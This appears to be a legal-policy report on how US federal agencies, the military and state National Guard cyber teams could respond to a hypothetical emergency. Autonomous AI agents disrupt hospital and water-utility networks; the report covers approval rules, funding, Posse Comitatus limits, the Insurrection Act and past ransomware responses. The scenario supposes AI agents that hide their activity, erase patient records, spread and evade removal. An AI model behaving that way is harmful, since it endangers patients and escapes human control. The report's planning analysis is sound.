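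| Cost | Who would pay, and the effect on the defence budget | Depends on which fund is available |
| Appropriateness | Whether helping is in the department's interest | Easier to show if military bases use the same water |
| Readiness | Whether the forces could still do their main jobs | Probably the hardest test |

None of the six tests requires knowing what caused the emergency, so military help can begin before attribution. But not knowing the cause could make the readiness test harder to pass. If a hostile state might be directing the agents, commanders will want to keep their best specialists defending military networks in case those networks are attacked next.

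The tests also leave out the danger to hospital patients. The risk test covers the safety of troops, but a mistake while restoring a hospital's network could disconnect equipment that is keeping a patient alive. CISA and the hospital would have to consider that danger themselves.

Who approves the request depends on the kind of help. The assistant secretary of defense for homeland defense can approve many requests after consulting the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the commands involved. The secretary of defense decides on responses to chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, and on most help to law enforcement. If CISA asked for specialists to restore pump controls, the assistant secretary could probably approve it. An FBI request for the same specialists to examine a seized server would probably go to the secretary, and lawyers would check it against the ban on using troops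 to enforce civilian law.

When the president has declared a disaster or emergency, FEMA can issue a mission assignment, an order that gives another federal agency a task and commits money to pay for it. The National Guard Bureau's *Domestic Operations Law and Policy* (2024), a handbook for military lawyers, describes these assignments as the usual way for FEMA to task the Defense Department. Once defense officials approve the task, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff releases the orders and a military command carries them out.

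The troops stay under federal military command. CISA could ask a military team to start with the children's hospital, but the team's commander would give the order.

The armed services begin billing within 30 days of the end of the month of the work, and send a final bill within 90 days of the event's end. The directive has no general test for when ordinary support should end, so a careful request would include one. For example, the team might leave once utility staff had controlled the pumps remotely for 24 hours without trouble.

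### Immediate response authority

Under immediate response authority, military commanders and certain civilian defense officials can help in some emergencies without waiting for approval from above. They can temporarily use the people and equipment they control to save lives, prevent suffering or limit great property damage within the United States. A civil authority must ask for the help, conditions must be "imminently serious", and there must be no time to get approval. The request can be oral if a written one follows, and a commander can't delay or refuse help because the requester can't promise to pay.

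The commander has to report the response up the chain of command immediately and reassess within 72 hours of the request whether the help is still necessary. People sometimes describe the authority as lasting only 72 hours, but the help can continue after that if the need remains. It should stop sooner if civil agencies have enough resources and have started work, or if a senior official orders it to end.

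*Air Force Cyber Law Primer* (Davis and Biller, 2022) calls immediate response the most common kind of request for military assistance, but says it should be a last resort. Immediate response is useful for getting physical help. If the agents left a town without running water, the local emergency manager could ask a nearby base for water trucks, which might arrive within an hour or two.

Help with computer networks is harder to get this way. According to Davis and Biller, the cyber policy allows an immediate response only when a lead federal agency for asset response or threat response requests it. An emergency manager who could get water trucks with one phone call would therefore have to go through CISA or the FBI to get network specialists. This keeps soldiers' work from conflicting with the federal response, but it adds a step when time is short.

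A commander could probably use the authority in a fast-moving AI incident, but only for limited tasks. If CISA asked for help, and patients would die before the Pentagon could answer, the commander could send specialists to a hospital that wanted them. The commander could not order a cloud company to shut down the agents' servers, because the authority excludes military power that is "regulatory, prescriptive, proscriptive, or compulsory". The authority also doesn't cover action against servers abroad.

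The practical limit may be more serious than the legal one. Commanders can send only what they control, and should meet military needs first. A typical base has people who run its network, but few of them will know how to find AI agents hiding in a hospital's systems.

### Who pays

The Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law, allows two kinds of declaration. A "major disaster" is a natural catastrophe or, "regardless of cause", a fire, flood or explosion. An "emergency" is any occasion when the president decides that states need federal help to save lives, protect property and public health, or avert a catastrophe.

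AI agents erasing patient records wouldn't fit the first definition. If they also damaged a dam's controls and flooded a town, the flood would fit it and could trigger disaster aid for the town, whether the cause was an attack, an accident or autonomous misbehaviour.

Presidents have some room to interpret the Stafford Act's definition of a major disaster. In 2020 Trump declared major disasters in all 50 states because of COVID-19, although the act's list of natural catastrophes includes storms and earthquakes but not disease. An emergency caused by software would be harder than a pandemic to describe as a natural catastrophe.

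The emergency definition fits the hospital and water case much better. A governor normally must request the declaration and show that the state has activated its response plan and can't cope alone. The president can act without a governor's request when the federal government has primary responsibility for the problem. Emergency aid is more limited than disaster aid, and spending on one emergency is capped at $5 million unless the president finds that more help is immediately necessary and reports to Congress.

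The Economy Act lets one federal agency buy goods or services from another without a declaration or a disaster, so CISA could use it on the first morning of an emergency. But CISA would need money in its own budget, and its head would have to decide that a private company couldn't do the work as cheaply or conveniently. That might be hard to show, since many companies sell help with cyber incidents. States can't use the act directly.

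The Cyber Response and Recovery Fund is more relevant to an AI emergency but small. Congress created it in 2021 and gave it $20 million a year for five years, while FEMA's disaster fund has recently received tens of billions a year. The homeland security secretary can make the money available by declaring a significant cyber incident, after finding that other resources are probably insufficient. The law defines such an incident much as Directive 41 does. CISA can then help public bodies and private companies without charging them.

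CISA could perhaps also use the fund to repay the Defense Department through an Economy Act order, although this is inferred from the two laws. The last of the five payments was for the budget year that ended in September 2026, so in a later emergency CISA would have to rely on whatever is left or on new money from Congress.

The Defense Department can work for free only if the law requires it, or if the law allows it and the right official agrees. When the military helps police, the assistant secretary can waive up to $500,000 in charges if the work is part of normal training or operations, or gives the troops equivalent training. An FBI request might therefore be easier to fund than one from CISA, even though it would be harder to approve.

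### The separate policy for cyber incidents

In June 2017 the Defense Department issued Directive-type Memorandum 17-007, an interim policy on military help with cyber incidents. Under this policy, officials still apply the six tests, but they are to pay particular attention to how the help would affect the department's own networks. Military staff can work on site, remotely or both.

Davis and Biller explain that the department will consider a request only if it includes two documents. In the first, the organisation receiving help acknowledges that federal support may include military help, provided through the lead federal agency. In the second, the organisation gives the department permission to access the systems and information involved.

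The need for permission sharply limits what the military can do about rented servers. A hospital can let a military team into its own network, but it can't give permission for the cloud company's machines, where the agents are running. If the team removed the agents from the hospital's computers, they could return an hour later. Stopping them on the rented servers would require the cloud company's permission, a court order or some other legal power.

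The network owner's permission also protects the people doing the work. The National Guard Bureau warns that Guard members who act on a network without it may break federal or state criminal law. It advises lawyers to agree in advance on the scope of the work, what happens to the data and who is liable if something goes wrong. For example, certain federal equipment may report all the data it collects to Cyber Command, and a hospital's lawyers would want to know whether that includes patient records.

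It is not entirely clear which version of the policy applies today. The memorandum was due to expire in June 2021, and the department was then turning it into a permanent policy. In 2024, the National Guard Bureau still called it the only publication on the subject, so the department had presumably extended it. No permanent replacement appears to be public, so it is safest to assume that responders would follow Directive 3025.18 and the 2017 conditions.

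Even military lawyers can lose track of which rules are current. In April 2018, the Defense Department removed its regulation on helping civil authorities from the Code of Federal Regulations (Department of Defense, *Defense Support of Civil Authorities*, 2018), but the Air Force's 2022 primer still cites it. Little changed in practice, because the department kept the rules as an internal instruction.

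### Which command would be in charge of the help

GAO, the audit office of Congress, found in *Civil Support* (2016) that the Defense Department hadn't settled which of its commands would support civil authorities in a cyber incident. A plan by Northern Command, which is responsible for defending North America, gave that command the job, but other guidance and defense officials named Cyber Command.

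Northern Command regularly works with FEMA after hurricanes, and Cyber Command has the network specialists, so each choice makes some sense. But a civil agency needs to know which command to deal with, and the two might set different priorities for the same team.

GAO also found that the guidance didn't specify what various defense offices should do in a cyber incident or explain the role of a dual-status commander, an officer with authority over both federal troops and the National Guard. In one cyber exercise, federal and Guard forces outside such a commander's control didn't work together well.

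The Defense Department also hadn't fully tested the procedure, and in a separate report that year GAO criticised it for not holding a top-level exercise of this kind of support. GAO also recommended a database of the National Guard's cyber skills, so that officials could quickly find out who was available.

The Defense Department agreed to clarify these roles but at first gave no timetable, according to Nextgov's *How should the Pentagon confront civil cyber emergencies?* (2016). The department issued the interim cyber policy in 2017 and added cyber incidents to its standing order for civil support in 2019. GAO then closed the recommendation as implemented, citing both steps and a draft instruction on dual-status commanders.

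That is progress, but less than "implemented" suggests. One of the three documents was temporary and another was a draft, and GAO's public summary does not specify which command would now be in charge. Congress had also required a comprehensive plan for how Cyber Command would support civil authorities, but the department submitted a collection of existing documents. According to GAO's *Defense Civil Support* (2017), these fully covered only two of the six required subjects and left out training.

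### Where the hospital and water case would lose time

Suppose that at 9 a.m. CISA realises it has too few specialists for the hospitals and utilities that need them. Directive 3025.18 sets no deadline for approving a request, and there appear to be no published figures on how long a cyber request takes. The times below are invented to illustrate which delays could be avoided.

| Step | Without preparation | With preparation |
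|---|---|---|
| CISA decides what it needs and writes the request | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Hospitals and utilities sign the two documents | 3 hours | Already signed |
| Agencies agree who will pay | 1 hour | Already agreed |
| The Defense Department applies the six tests and approves the request | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| A command chooses a team, which starts work | 6 hours, including travel | 1 hour, working remotely |
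| Total | 15 hours | 6 hours |

With preparation, the team would start at 3 p.m. instead of midnight. AI developers were due to report at 6 p.m. on what they had found in their logs.

Collecting the signatures could take much longer than three hours. Each hospital and utility has to give its own permission, and a hospital that rents its records system may also need its supplier to agree. The lawyers who normally review the documents might have lost their email. CISA could avoid much of this delay by asking hospitals and utilities to sign standard forms in advance, although some would reasonably refuse to give the military open-ended access. A form that took effect only when the hospital's director confirmed it by phone might be easier to accept.

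Of the options in the table, working remotely saves the most time, but it conflicts with containment because a hospital that disconnects from the internet to keep the agents out also blocks the military team. Specialists would have to travel there, so CISA should ask which sites are disconnected before it writes the request.

CISA could also ask a nearby commander for an immediate response while the ordinary request was pending. If one of the bases had suitable specialists, they could start work at the worst-affected hospital that morning, once the hospital had given permission. Local officials could separately ask for water trucks and medics. None of these steps would require knowing who or what was directing the agents.

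## The Posse Comitatus Act and the Insurrection Act

When a civil agency borrows federal troops for an AI emergency, the Posse Comitatus Act generally bars those troops from enforcing civilian law. The Insurrection Act is the most important exception. No court appears to have applied either act to an AI system, so their effect in an AI emergency has to be inferred from older cases.

### What the Posse Comitatus Act forbids

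A posse comitatus was originally a group of local people a sheriff summoned to help enforce the law. Congress passed the Posse Comitatus Act in 1878, after federal troops had policed polling places in the South. Its current text in the United States Code, *Use of Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, and Space Force* (2021), makes it a crime to wilfully use any part of those five services "to execute the laws" unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. The maximum penalty is two years in prison.

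Until 2021 the Posse Comitatus Act named only the Army and the Air Force, though regulations extended similar limits to the Navy and Marines. The act does not cover the Coast Guard or National Guard members under state command, according to an Oregon Legislature document. It applies to Cyber Command's uniformed staff because they come mostly from the five services the act now names.

Prosecutions under the Posse Comitatus Act are almost unknown. The Congressional Research Service's *The Posse Comitatus Act and Related Matters* (2018) finds that the act has its greatest effect through the armed forces' habit of complying with it. A state can also sue to stop a violation, and a defendant can ask a judge to exclude evidence that soldiers helped collect.

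Courts use three overlapping tests to decide whether troops have executed the law. *Newsom v. Trump* (2025), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California on troops in Los Angeles, sets them out with examples.

- **Compulsion.** Troops may not use military power to regulate, forbid or compel what civilians do. The Navy passed this test when it housed and transported a prisoner who was in FBI custody.
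- **Direct involvement.** Troops may not take a direct, active part in enforcing the law. In an earlier case, the Air Force could tell customs officers about an unidentified aircraft because the officers did the searching themselves.
- **Pervasiveness.** Military activity may not pervade the work of civilian authorities. One army officer who joined a sheriff's drug investigation did not break this rule.

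The scale of military involvement matters as well as its type. One Cyber Command specialist could probably explain some code to an FBI agent without breaking the law, but it would probably be illegal for fifty specialists to run the investigation while two FBI agents only sign the paperwork.

### What the armed forces may still do for the police

Sections 271–284 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code set out how the armed forces can help law enforcement. The forces may share information collected in the normal course of training or operations, lend equipment and give expert advice. Section 284 allows further support against drug trafficking and transnational organised crime, which might be useful if a criminal gang were running the agents. But section 275 requires the secretary of defense to keep service members from directly taking part in searches, seizures, arrests and similar activity, unless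 another law allows it.

Defense Department Instruction 3025.21 turns these statutes into rules for commanders. Under its military-purpose doctrine, the armed forces may take actions whose main purpose is military or related to foreign affairs, even if the police also benefit. For example, the department can investigate an intrusion into its own network and give the FBI what it finds. The department can't use a military purpose as a pretext for police work.

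In an AI emergency, it would be hard to decide how far the military purpose extends. Suppose AI agents attack an Army base through the computers of a nearby water utility. The Army has a real interest in those computers, but a much weaker one in the computers of every other utility in the state.

The instruction also lets commanders act in extreme emergencies to quell "large-scale, unexpected civil disturbances" when they can't reach the president in time and local authorities have lost control. This authority is for riots, so it wouldn't cover AI agents in a hospital's network.

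Congress made a separate exception for weapons of mass destruction. Under section 282, the attorney general can ask for military help with an emergency involving such a weapon if the attorney general and the secretary of defense find that civilian agencies lack the necessary expertise. Troops may then operate equipment to monitor, contain, disable or dispose of the weapon. They generally can't make arrests or search for evidence unless someone's life is in immediate danger and the police can't act.

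Section 282 covers only crimes involving explosives, poisons, pathogens or radiation, so harmful software would not qualify, even though "contain" and "disable" seem to describe what responders would want to do to an AI system. If a model had helped somebody make a pathogen, the exception could cover the pathogen but probably not the model.

### United States v. Dreyer

The closest precedent for a military search of civilian computers is a child pornography case. An agent of the Naval Criminal Investigative Service (NCIS) in Georgia used a program called RoundUp to look for computers sharing known illegal images. The agent searched all of Washington state without trying to single out members of the armed forces, and used a subpoena to trace an internet address to Michael Dreyer, a civilian. NCIS gave the case to local police. A court convicted Dreyer and sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

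Dreyer argued that the Navy had no right to investigate him. The government replied that the search had a military purpose because many service members live in Washington state. A three-judge Ninth Circuit panel rejected the government's argument in *United States v. Dreyer* (2014), because it would let the military look for crime on every computer in any state with a base. All three judges found a violation, and two ruled that prosecutors could not use the evidence. The third, Judge Diarmuid O'Scannlain, thought this remedy went too far.

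A larger group of judges from the same court reheard the case in 2015 and agreed that NCIS had broken the rules. They also confirmed that the limits apply to the agency's civilian employees (Willamette Law Online, *United States v. Dreyer*, 2015), so a military organisation can't avoid them by giving the work to civilians.

The judges disagreed with the panel about the remedy and let prosecutors keep the evidence. The ABA Journal's *9th Circuit* quotes their reason, that the government should first get "the opportunity to self-correct". They left open the possibility of excluding evidence if violations continued, though Judge John Owens and two colleagues objected to leaving it open.

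The court's finding of a violation is the more important part of the ruling for an AI emergency. RoundUp found files that people were openly sharing on a public network, so the agent didn't have to break into anything, but the search was still unlawful. A military team that scanned every hospital and utility in a state to help the FBI find a culprit would be in a similar position.

A scan that only aimed to find and remove the agents is harder to classify. If nobody had directed the agents, there might be no crime to investigate, and removing them might not count as executing the law. But the team would not know at first whether anyone had directed the agents, and its results would probably go to the FBI anyway. A judge might also not repeat the ruling on remedy, because the military has now had its chance to correct itself.

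### Troops in Los Angeles and Chicago

In June 2025 President Trump sent about 4,000 California National Guard members and 700 Marines to Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids. He took command of the Guard under 10 U.S.C. 12406, which applies during an invasion or rebellion, or when the president is "unable with the regular forces" to execute federal law. He did not invoke the Insurrection Act.

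California sued, raising the separate questions of whether Trump could take command of the Guard and what federal troops could do once in the city. Judge Charles Breyer ruled on the second question in *Newsom v. Trump* on 2 September 2025, after a three-day trial. He found that the government had wilfully and systematically violated the Posse Comitatus Act. Troops had blocked roads, controlled crowds and set up perimeters during raids. In the town of Mecca, they outnumbered the federal agents they were supposedly protecting by about 100.

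The Army's training slides listed 12 forbidden police functions, but Defense Department lawyers told the troops that they could perform four of them: security patrols, traffic control, crowd control and riot control. The lawyers reasoned that the president had inherent power to protect federal staff, property and functions. Breyer rejected this argument because the Posse Comitatus Act allows only express exceptions. He accepted that guarding federal buildings usually isn't law enforcement, and he treated the Marines' brief detention of a veteran outside a federal building as too isolated to break the law.

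An Army representative had advised federal agencies to replace the word "security" with "protection" in their requests, and "surveillance" with "detect, monitor, and report". Breyer treated this as a sign that officials knew they were getting around the law. If the FBI wanted soldiers to close a data centre, calling the job "protection of computing infrastructure" would not make it lawful.

Breyer's order barred the troops in California from searches, seizures, evidence collection and other police work. The Ninth Circuit then paused it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Can’t Deploy National Guard in Los Angeles, Judge Says*. No final decision on the appeal appears to be public, so other courts may find his ruling persuasive, but it is not settled law.

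The Supreme Court addressed the first question in *Trump v. Illinois*, decided on 23 December 2025, a case about Chicago, where Trump had called up 300 members of the Illinois Guard. The government argued that "regular forces" meant civilian officers, such as immigration agents, but the majority concluded that the phrase probably means the regular military. Under that reading, a president relying on this part of the statute must have legal authority to enforce the law with regular troops and still be unable to enforce it with them.

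The government's own argument made that condition hard to meet. It said that protecting federal staff and property did not count as executing the laws, so the Posse Comitatus Act did not bar the mission. But the call-up statute lets a president use the Guard only when he can't execute the laws, so a mission that didn't involve executing them could hardly justify a call-up.

*Trump v. Illinois* was a preliminary order, and the majority did not say whether courts can review a president's factual findings. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who agreed with the result on narrower grounds, wrote that the order did not address the Insurrection Act or affect the president's claimed power to protect federal property with regular troops. He warned that presidents might now use regular troops more often than the Guard. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, dissented and doubted most of the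 majority's reasoning.

The government then retreated in the other cases. California regained control of its Guard on 31 December. A week later, the government withdrew its request to continue a similar deployment in Oregon while it appealed, though it reserved the right to make new arguments, according to a Ninth Circuit order (2026).

On 23 October 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled 2–1 that the original call-up of the California National Guard had been unlawful. The majority defined a rebellion as "a violent, armed, organized, open and avowed uprising against the government as a whole", according to the Los Angeles Times' *9th Circuit blocks path for Trump to again deploy national guard* (2026). It found that the president's claim of a rebellion fell outside the "range of honest judgment" that courts must respect. Judge Mark Bennett dissented because he thought the court should not have ruled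 when the government wanted to drop its appeal (FOX LA, *Trump's National Guard deployment to LA was unlawful, court rules*). The decision concerned who commanded the Guard and did not settle the appeal over police work.

### Which tasks troops could do in the hospital and water case

The table sorts the main tasks in responding to an AI emergency by how a court would probably treat them. It assumes that the president has neither invoked the Insurrection Act nor found that a foreign state has attacked. The judgements are inferences from the statutes and cases above.

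| Task | Likely position | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the FBI or CISA technical advice | Lawful | The statutes expressly allow expert advice |
| Sharing threat data from military networks | Lawful | The military collected it in its normal work |
| Scanning a hospital's network with its permission | Probably lawful | Nobody is under compulsion, but gathering evidence could cross the line |
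| Scanning civilian networks across a state | Doubtful, and probably barred if the aim is to find a culprit | *Dreyer* |
| Guarding a federal data centre | Probably lawful | Guarding federal property usually isn't law enforcement |
| Guarding a private data centre | Doubtful | Patrols and crowd control are police functions |
| Seizing servers | Probably barred | Section 275 rules out direct part in seizures |
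| Forcibly closing a data centre | Probably barred | This is compulsion of a private company |

The lawful tasks can become unlawful. Sharing data the military already has is safe, but if the FBI asks Cyber Command to collect more, Cyber Command starts to look like an investigator. A military team cleaning a hospital's network will come across logs that show what the AI agents did. It would be safer for an FBI agent on site to copy those logs, since evidence collection was on Breyer's list of forbidden work.

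Troops could still help with a seizure. If the FBI had a warrant for the servers, its agents could disconnect them and an Army truck could probably carry them away, much as the Navy transported the FBI's prisoner.

Apart from any limits on using soldiers, the government needs legal authority to close a data centre by force. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over steel mills to keep them running through a strike. The Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he couldn't do this without authority from Congress. A president who ordered a private data centre to shut down might face the same objection, even if he sent only civilians.

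Whether the Posse Comitatus Act restricts a military response could depend on who is responsible for the emergency. Lawyers generally accept that fighting off a foreign attack is national defence, not law enforcement, so the Act would not prohibit it. The military might therefore be allowed to disable a server in Ohio if a foreign intelligence service was running the AI agents, but not if a careless company was. No court appears to have considered such a case, and the server's owner would still have constitutional rights. This distinction gives officials who want military help a motive to favour the foreign explanation before they have the evidence.

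### Could an AI system trigger the Insurrection Act?

The Insurrection Act (10 U.S.C. 251–255) lets the president use the armed forces to enforce the law at home. President Dwight Eisenhower used it in 1957 to enforce school desegregation in Little Rock, Arkansas. It appears to have been last invoked in 1992, during the Los Angeles riots. *The Insurrection Act, Explained* (Goitein 2022) calls the law "vague and rarely used" but says it does not give the president unlimited power.

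It has three triggers.

| Section | What must be happening | Could AI agents alone meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| 251 | An insurrection against a state's government, and a request from its legislature or governor | Very unlikely |
| 252 | Unlawful obstructions, combinations, assemblages or rebellion that make it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts | Arguable, but weak |
| 253 | Insurrection, domestic violence, an unlawful combination or a conspiracy that deprives people of rights the state can't or won't protect, or that obstructs federal law | Unlikely |

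The act's earlier sections contain all of its grounds for deploying troops. Section 254 requires the president to issue a proclamation ordering the insurgents to disperse, and section 255 extends the act to Guam and the Virgin Islands.

Most of these words are a poor fit for AI agents acting without human rebels. An insurrection is normally an uprising of people, and so is a rebellion under the Ninth Circuit's definition, although the court was interpreting a different statute. Agents that hide their activity are hardly "open and avowed". Lawyers use "combination" and "conspiracy" for people who act together. "Domestic violence" is an old constitutional phrase for riots and similar disorder.

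"Unlawful obstructions" in section 252 is the most promising phrase because it doesn't mention people. If the agents disabled the computer systems of the federal courts in several states, judges could not issue orders or receive filings. A president could then say that the obstruction had made it impracticable to enforce the law through the courts.

There are two good replies to this argument. Laws bind people and companies, so it is unclear whether software can do anything "unlawful" by itself. Congress was also plainly thinking of crowds when it wrote section 254, which requires the president to tell insurgents to go peaceably "to their abodes". That instruction makes no sense if the insurgents are programs.

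The hospital and water case is weaker still. Federal courts would be open, and a judge could order the cloud companies to stop the servers. The companies would probably obey, so enforcing the law through the courts would remain practicable.

Human involvement makes the triggers much easier to meet. If a criminal group was directing the agents, it might count as a "conspiracy" under section 253. If the outages led to looting that the police couldn't control, the president could send troops to deal with the looters, although this wouldn't stop the agents.

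A valid invocation of the Insurrection Act would lift the ban on using soldiers to enforce the law, but soldiers would normally still need a warrant to search a company's premises. Section 252 also concerns the enforcement of existing laws, so the government would need to identify a law that the data centre was breaking.

### The change of 2006 and its repeal

A past version of the Insurrection Act came closer to covering AI emergencies. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, President George W. Bush's administration and Louisiana's governor, Kathleen Blanco, argued over who should command the troops in New Orleans. In October 2006, a defence spending law amended section 253 (then section 333) to list situations in which the president could use the armed forces to restore public order. The list included natural disasters, epidemics, terrorist attacks and any "other condition".

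An AI emergency could easily have counted as an "other condition". The outages alone would not have been enough, because the president also had to find that domestic violence had gone beyond what state authorities could control. But the amendment made the cause of the disorder almost irrelevant, so it would have suited an emergency whose cause nobody knew. The amendment also required the president to report to Congress every 14 days.

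All 50 governors objected that Congress had made the change without consulting them, and that it could confuse the chain of command in a disaster, when governors normally control the Guard. Senators Patrick Leahy and Kit Bond led an effort to undo the change, and Congress restored the earlier text in January 2008.

This history makes a broad reading of today's act harder to defend. In 2006 Congress extended the act to almost any kind of emergency, then repealed the change within 16 months. Even the 2006 version required violence, so a president who used the current text for an AI emergency without human rebels would be claiming more power than that version gave. However, the repeal doesn't prove what the older words mean, because Congress had written them long before and was only restoring them.

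### Who would stop an unlawful deployment

The president's lawyers might reply that the decision is his to make. In *Martin v. Mott* (1827), the Supreme Court treated the president as the judge of whether an emergency justified calling up the militia. Section 252 also supports their argument, because it applies whenever the president "considers" that its conditions exist. Section 253 does not use that word in describing its conditions, which gives a court slightly more to examine.

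In *Deference, the Insurrection Act, and the Statutory History*, Braver (2026) argues that courts must look at how the act developed when deciding how far to defer to the president. The early history can support either side. The Militia Act of 1792 let the president act against obstruction of federal law only after a judge had confirmed that the courts could not cope. Congress soon dropped that condition, perhaps because it wanted the president to decide alone. Breyer took the original requirement as evidence that Congress expects courts to have some oversight.

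The Ninth Circuit's October ruling suggests that judges will at least check whether a president's claim is honest and plausible. Somin (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*, considers it an important decision on the review of emergency powers. *Trump v. Illinois* also makes it harder for a president to avoid using the Insurrection Act, because it rules out the easiest alternative. According to the legal website Just Security, the two remaining routes are the Insurrection Act and a claim of inherent constitutional power, and the ruling's reasoning creates obstacles to both.

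Courts may rule too late to affect the response to an AI emergency, since AI agents could spread and soldiers could shut down a data centre within an afternoon. Breyer first ruled against the Los Angeles call-up within days, but the Ninth Circuit suspended his order and did not finally decide the question until more than 16 months after the troops arrived.

The first check would therefore be the military's own lawyers and commanders. The evidence from Los Angeles is mixed. At a briefing on the day of the first call-up, everyone present agreed that federal Guard members could not do police work, and the troops were trained accordingly. The Defense Department's top leadership later issued an instruction that four of the forbidden functions were allowed, and the troops followed it.

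## National Guard cyber units under state command

A governor doesn't need to ask the Defense Department for help if the state's own National Guard can do the work. Governors have sent Guard cyber teams to cities, counties, schools and at least one hospital after cyberattacks. These deployments show how the arrangement works, but people were apparently behind all of the attacks, so it is unclear how well it would work against an AI system acting on its own.

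### Who commands, who pays and which limits apply

A Guard team's legal status determines who commands it.

| | State active duty | Title 32 | Title 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | Governor | Governor | President |
| Who pays | State | Federal government | Federal government |
| Posse Comitatus Act | Does not apply | Generally does not apply | Applies |
| Typical cyber work | Helping a city after an attack | Training, and missions the defense secretary agrees to fund | Working for Cyber Command |

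State active duty is the simplest status to start. When hackers attacked Saint Paul, Minnesota, the governor's *Emergency Executive Order 25-08* (2025) contained only three short instructions. They let the adjutant general, who runs the state's Guard, call up people and equipment, buy what the mission needed and charge the cost to the state's general fund.

Title 32 covers the Guard's routine training. It also lets the defense secretary pay for homeland defense activities under a governor's command, such as protecting infrastructure critical to national security, normally for up to 180 days. That money is for protection from "a threat or aggression against the United States", and such a threat or aggression could be hard to show before anybody knows what caused an AI emergency.

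Guard members work under different rules once they enter federal service under Title 10, even if they are the same people using the same computers. Suppose a Guard specialist on state active duty is helping state police collect evidence from a water utility, as some states' laws would allow. If the president took her team into federal service, she would generally have to stop. Recent court rulings limit when a president can take Guard members into federal service over a governor's objection.

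Exemption from the Posse Comitatus Act doesn't give a Guard team any powers. The team still needs the owner's permission, a warrant or some other authority in state law before it accesses a private server, and the Constitution's limits on searches still apply. The District of Columbia has no governor, and its Guard always answers to the president.

### How many people there are

Minnesota's figures illustrate how small these teams are. In January 2026 the Minnesota National Guard (2026) told state legislators that it had about 50 cyber troops. Forty belong to a part-time cyber protection team, five belong to a smaller part-time unit, and four work full time in a coordination office that plans, buys equipment and keeps in touch with other agencies. About 90% of the force have full-time civilian jobs, mostly in companies or government. Specialised training takes seven months to two years, so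 a state can't quickly expand its team once an emergency starts.

National figures are older and harder to compare. *Guard cyber teams key asset in cyber defense* (Soucy, 2019) reports that the Guard had more than 3,900 cyber troops in November 2019, including full-time units working directly for Cyber Command. Three teams were always mobilised, so governors could not rely on having everyone in that total. *Why is the National Guard deployed for St. Paul cyberattack?* (Minnesota Star Tribune, 2025) reports 23 Guard cybersecurity units. States without a large unit usually have a small network defence team.

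Some states keep people on duty between emergencies. In 2024, Maryland set up a cyber task force whose Guard members serve on state active duty. They include analysts, engineers and penetration testers (people who attack a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses), according to a National Guard article.

States can also lend each other teams through the Emergency Management Assistance Compact, which all 50 states have joined. The borrowing state normally directs the team and repays its costs. The compact doesn't let visiting Guard members use military force for any purpose the Posse Comitatus Act would forbid the Army, so a borrowed team may have less freedom than a local one. Lending works best when only one state is in trouble. In the hospital and water case, a governor whose hospitals were still working might prefer to keep the team at home.

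### Permission and equipment

Governors have used National Guard cyber teams outside government networks, although an older National Guard article says that members of its cyber protection units work only on Defense Department and government networks, including those of states. In October 2020 ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, hit the University of Vermont Medical Center, a private non-profit hospital. A week later Governor Phil Scott sent a Guard cyber team to help check thousands of the hospital's computers for malicious software. The hospital didn't get its main patient records system back until late November.

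The nearest precedent for the hospital and water case is Vermont, where the hospital wanted the Guard's help. A private hospital can sign the written agreement that a Guard team needs as easily as a city can.

Federal equipment complicates these agreements because some of it may send data to Cyber Command. A 2016 Defense Department policy lets Guard members use the department's networks and software to advise and assist outside organisations, but only incidentally to military training. Minnesota avoids much of the problem by buying its own kits, which contain laptops, forensic software, devices for monitoring network traffic and a separate mobile internet connection. A team can use that connection to work inside a hospital that has disconnected from the internet.

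### Texas and Louisiana, 2019

On 16 August 2019, ransomware struck more than 20 local governments in Texas at almost the same time. The attacker had got in through an outside technology company that many of them used. The Texas Department of Information Resources, a civil agency, led the response. Guard members worked alongside the state police, university specialists and federal agencies. Within about a week, state teams had visited every site and handed the remaining recovery work to the local governments. The state knew of no government that had paid the ransom.

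Public accounts rarely separate the Guard's work in Texas from that of the other teams, so its effect is hard to judge. But the state teams were able to clean and restore computers without knowing who was responsible for the attacks. US prosecutors didn't announce charges against a Russian man until November 2021, more than two years after the teams had finished.

A few weeks before the Texas emergency, on 24 July 2019, Louisiana Governor John Bel Edwards declared a statewide emergency after ransomware hit school systems in three parishes, the state's equivalent of counties. The governor's emergency preparedness office coordinated the response, and the Guard, the state police and the state's technology office supplied specialists. In December the Guard helped New Orleans after an attack made the city shut down its computers.

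There appear to be no reliable public figures for how many Guard members helped the Louisiana schools or when they left. State law provides a useful check, because the governor's emergency declarations expire after 30 days unless he renews them.

### Saint Paul, 2025

The 2025 attack on Saint Paul is much better documented. On 25 July the city's security software flagged strange activity on a backup server at its water utility. The city hired a private response firm the next day. On 28 July the intruders tried to encrypt the city's servers, so officials shut down the whole network. Governor Tim Walz called up the Guard on 29 July, after the mayor asked for help.

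The Star Tribune reports that the team arrived within a few hours of the request, and that 13 members were working there by the next day. The total eventually reached 34. City of Saint Paul's *Saint Paul's Response to Digital Security Incident* (2025) describes what they did:

- They helped put security software on thousands of city devices, a job that was 81% complete by 6 August.
- They worked with state and county staff to give police and fire vehicles backup access to the dispatch system.
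- They helped run an event in an auditorium where more than 3,000 employees reset their passwords and had their devices checked.

The city led the response throughout, under its own incident commander. The FBI ran the criminal investigation, and the private firm led the forensic work. This division of work, with the Guard helping to restore systems, is close to the one in Directive 41. Emergency calls continued without interruption, and the city paid its employees on time. It refused to pay the ransom, and on 11 August the criminals published some of its data.

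The Guard left on 14 August, after 17 days, and handed its tasks to the city's technology office and contractors. By 22 October the city had still restored only 75% of its systems, according to Route Fifty's *St. Paul officials still dealing with summer cyberattack’s fallout* (2025). The governor's order would have lasted until the emergency subsided, so the Guard could have stayed longer. Leaving was probably the right choice, since the remaining work was slow rebuilding that didn't require soldiers.

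The city described the mission as a success, but it was thanking its helpers and had reason to present the response well. Nobody knows how long contractors alone would have taken. The mission used 34 people, about two thirds of Minnesota's current cyber force, so a second city in similar trouble that week would have got little help.

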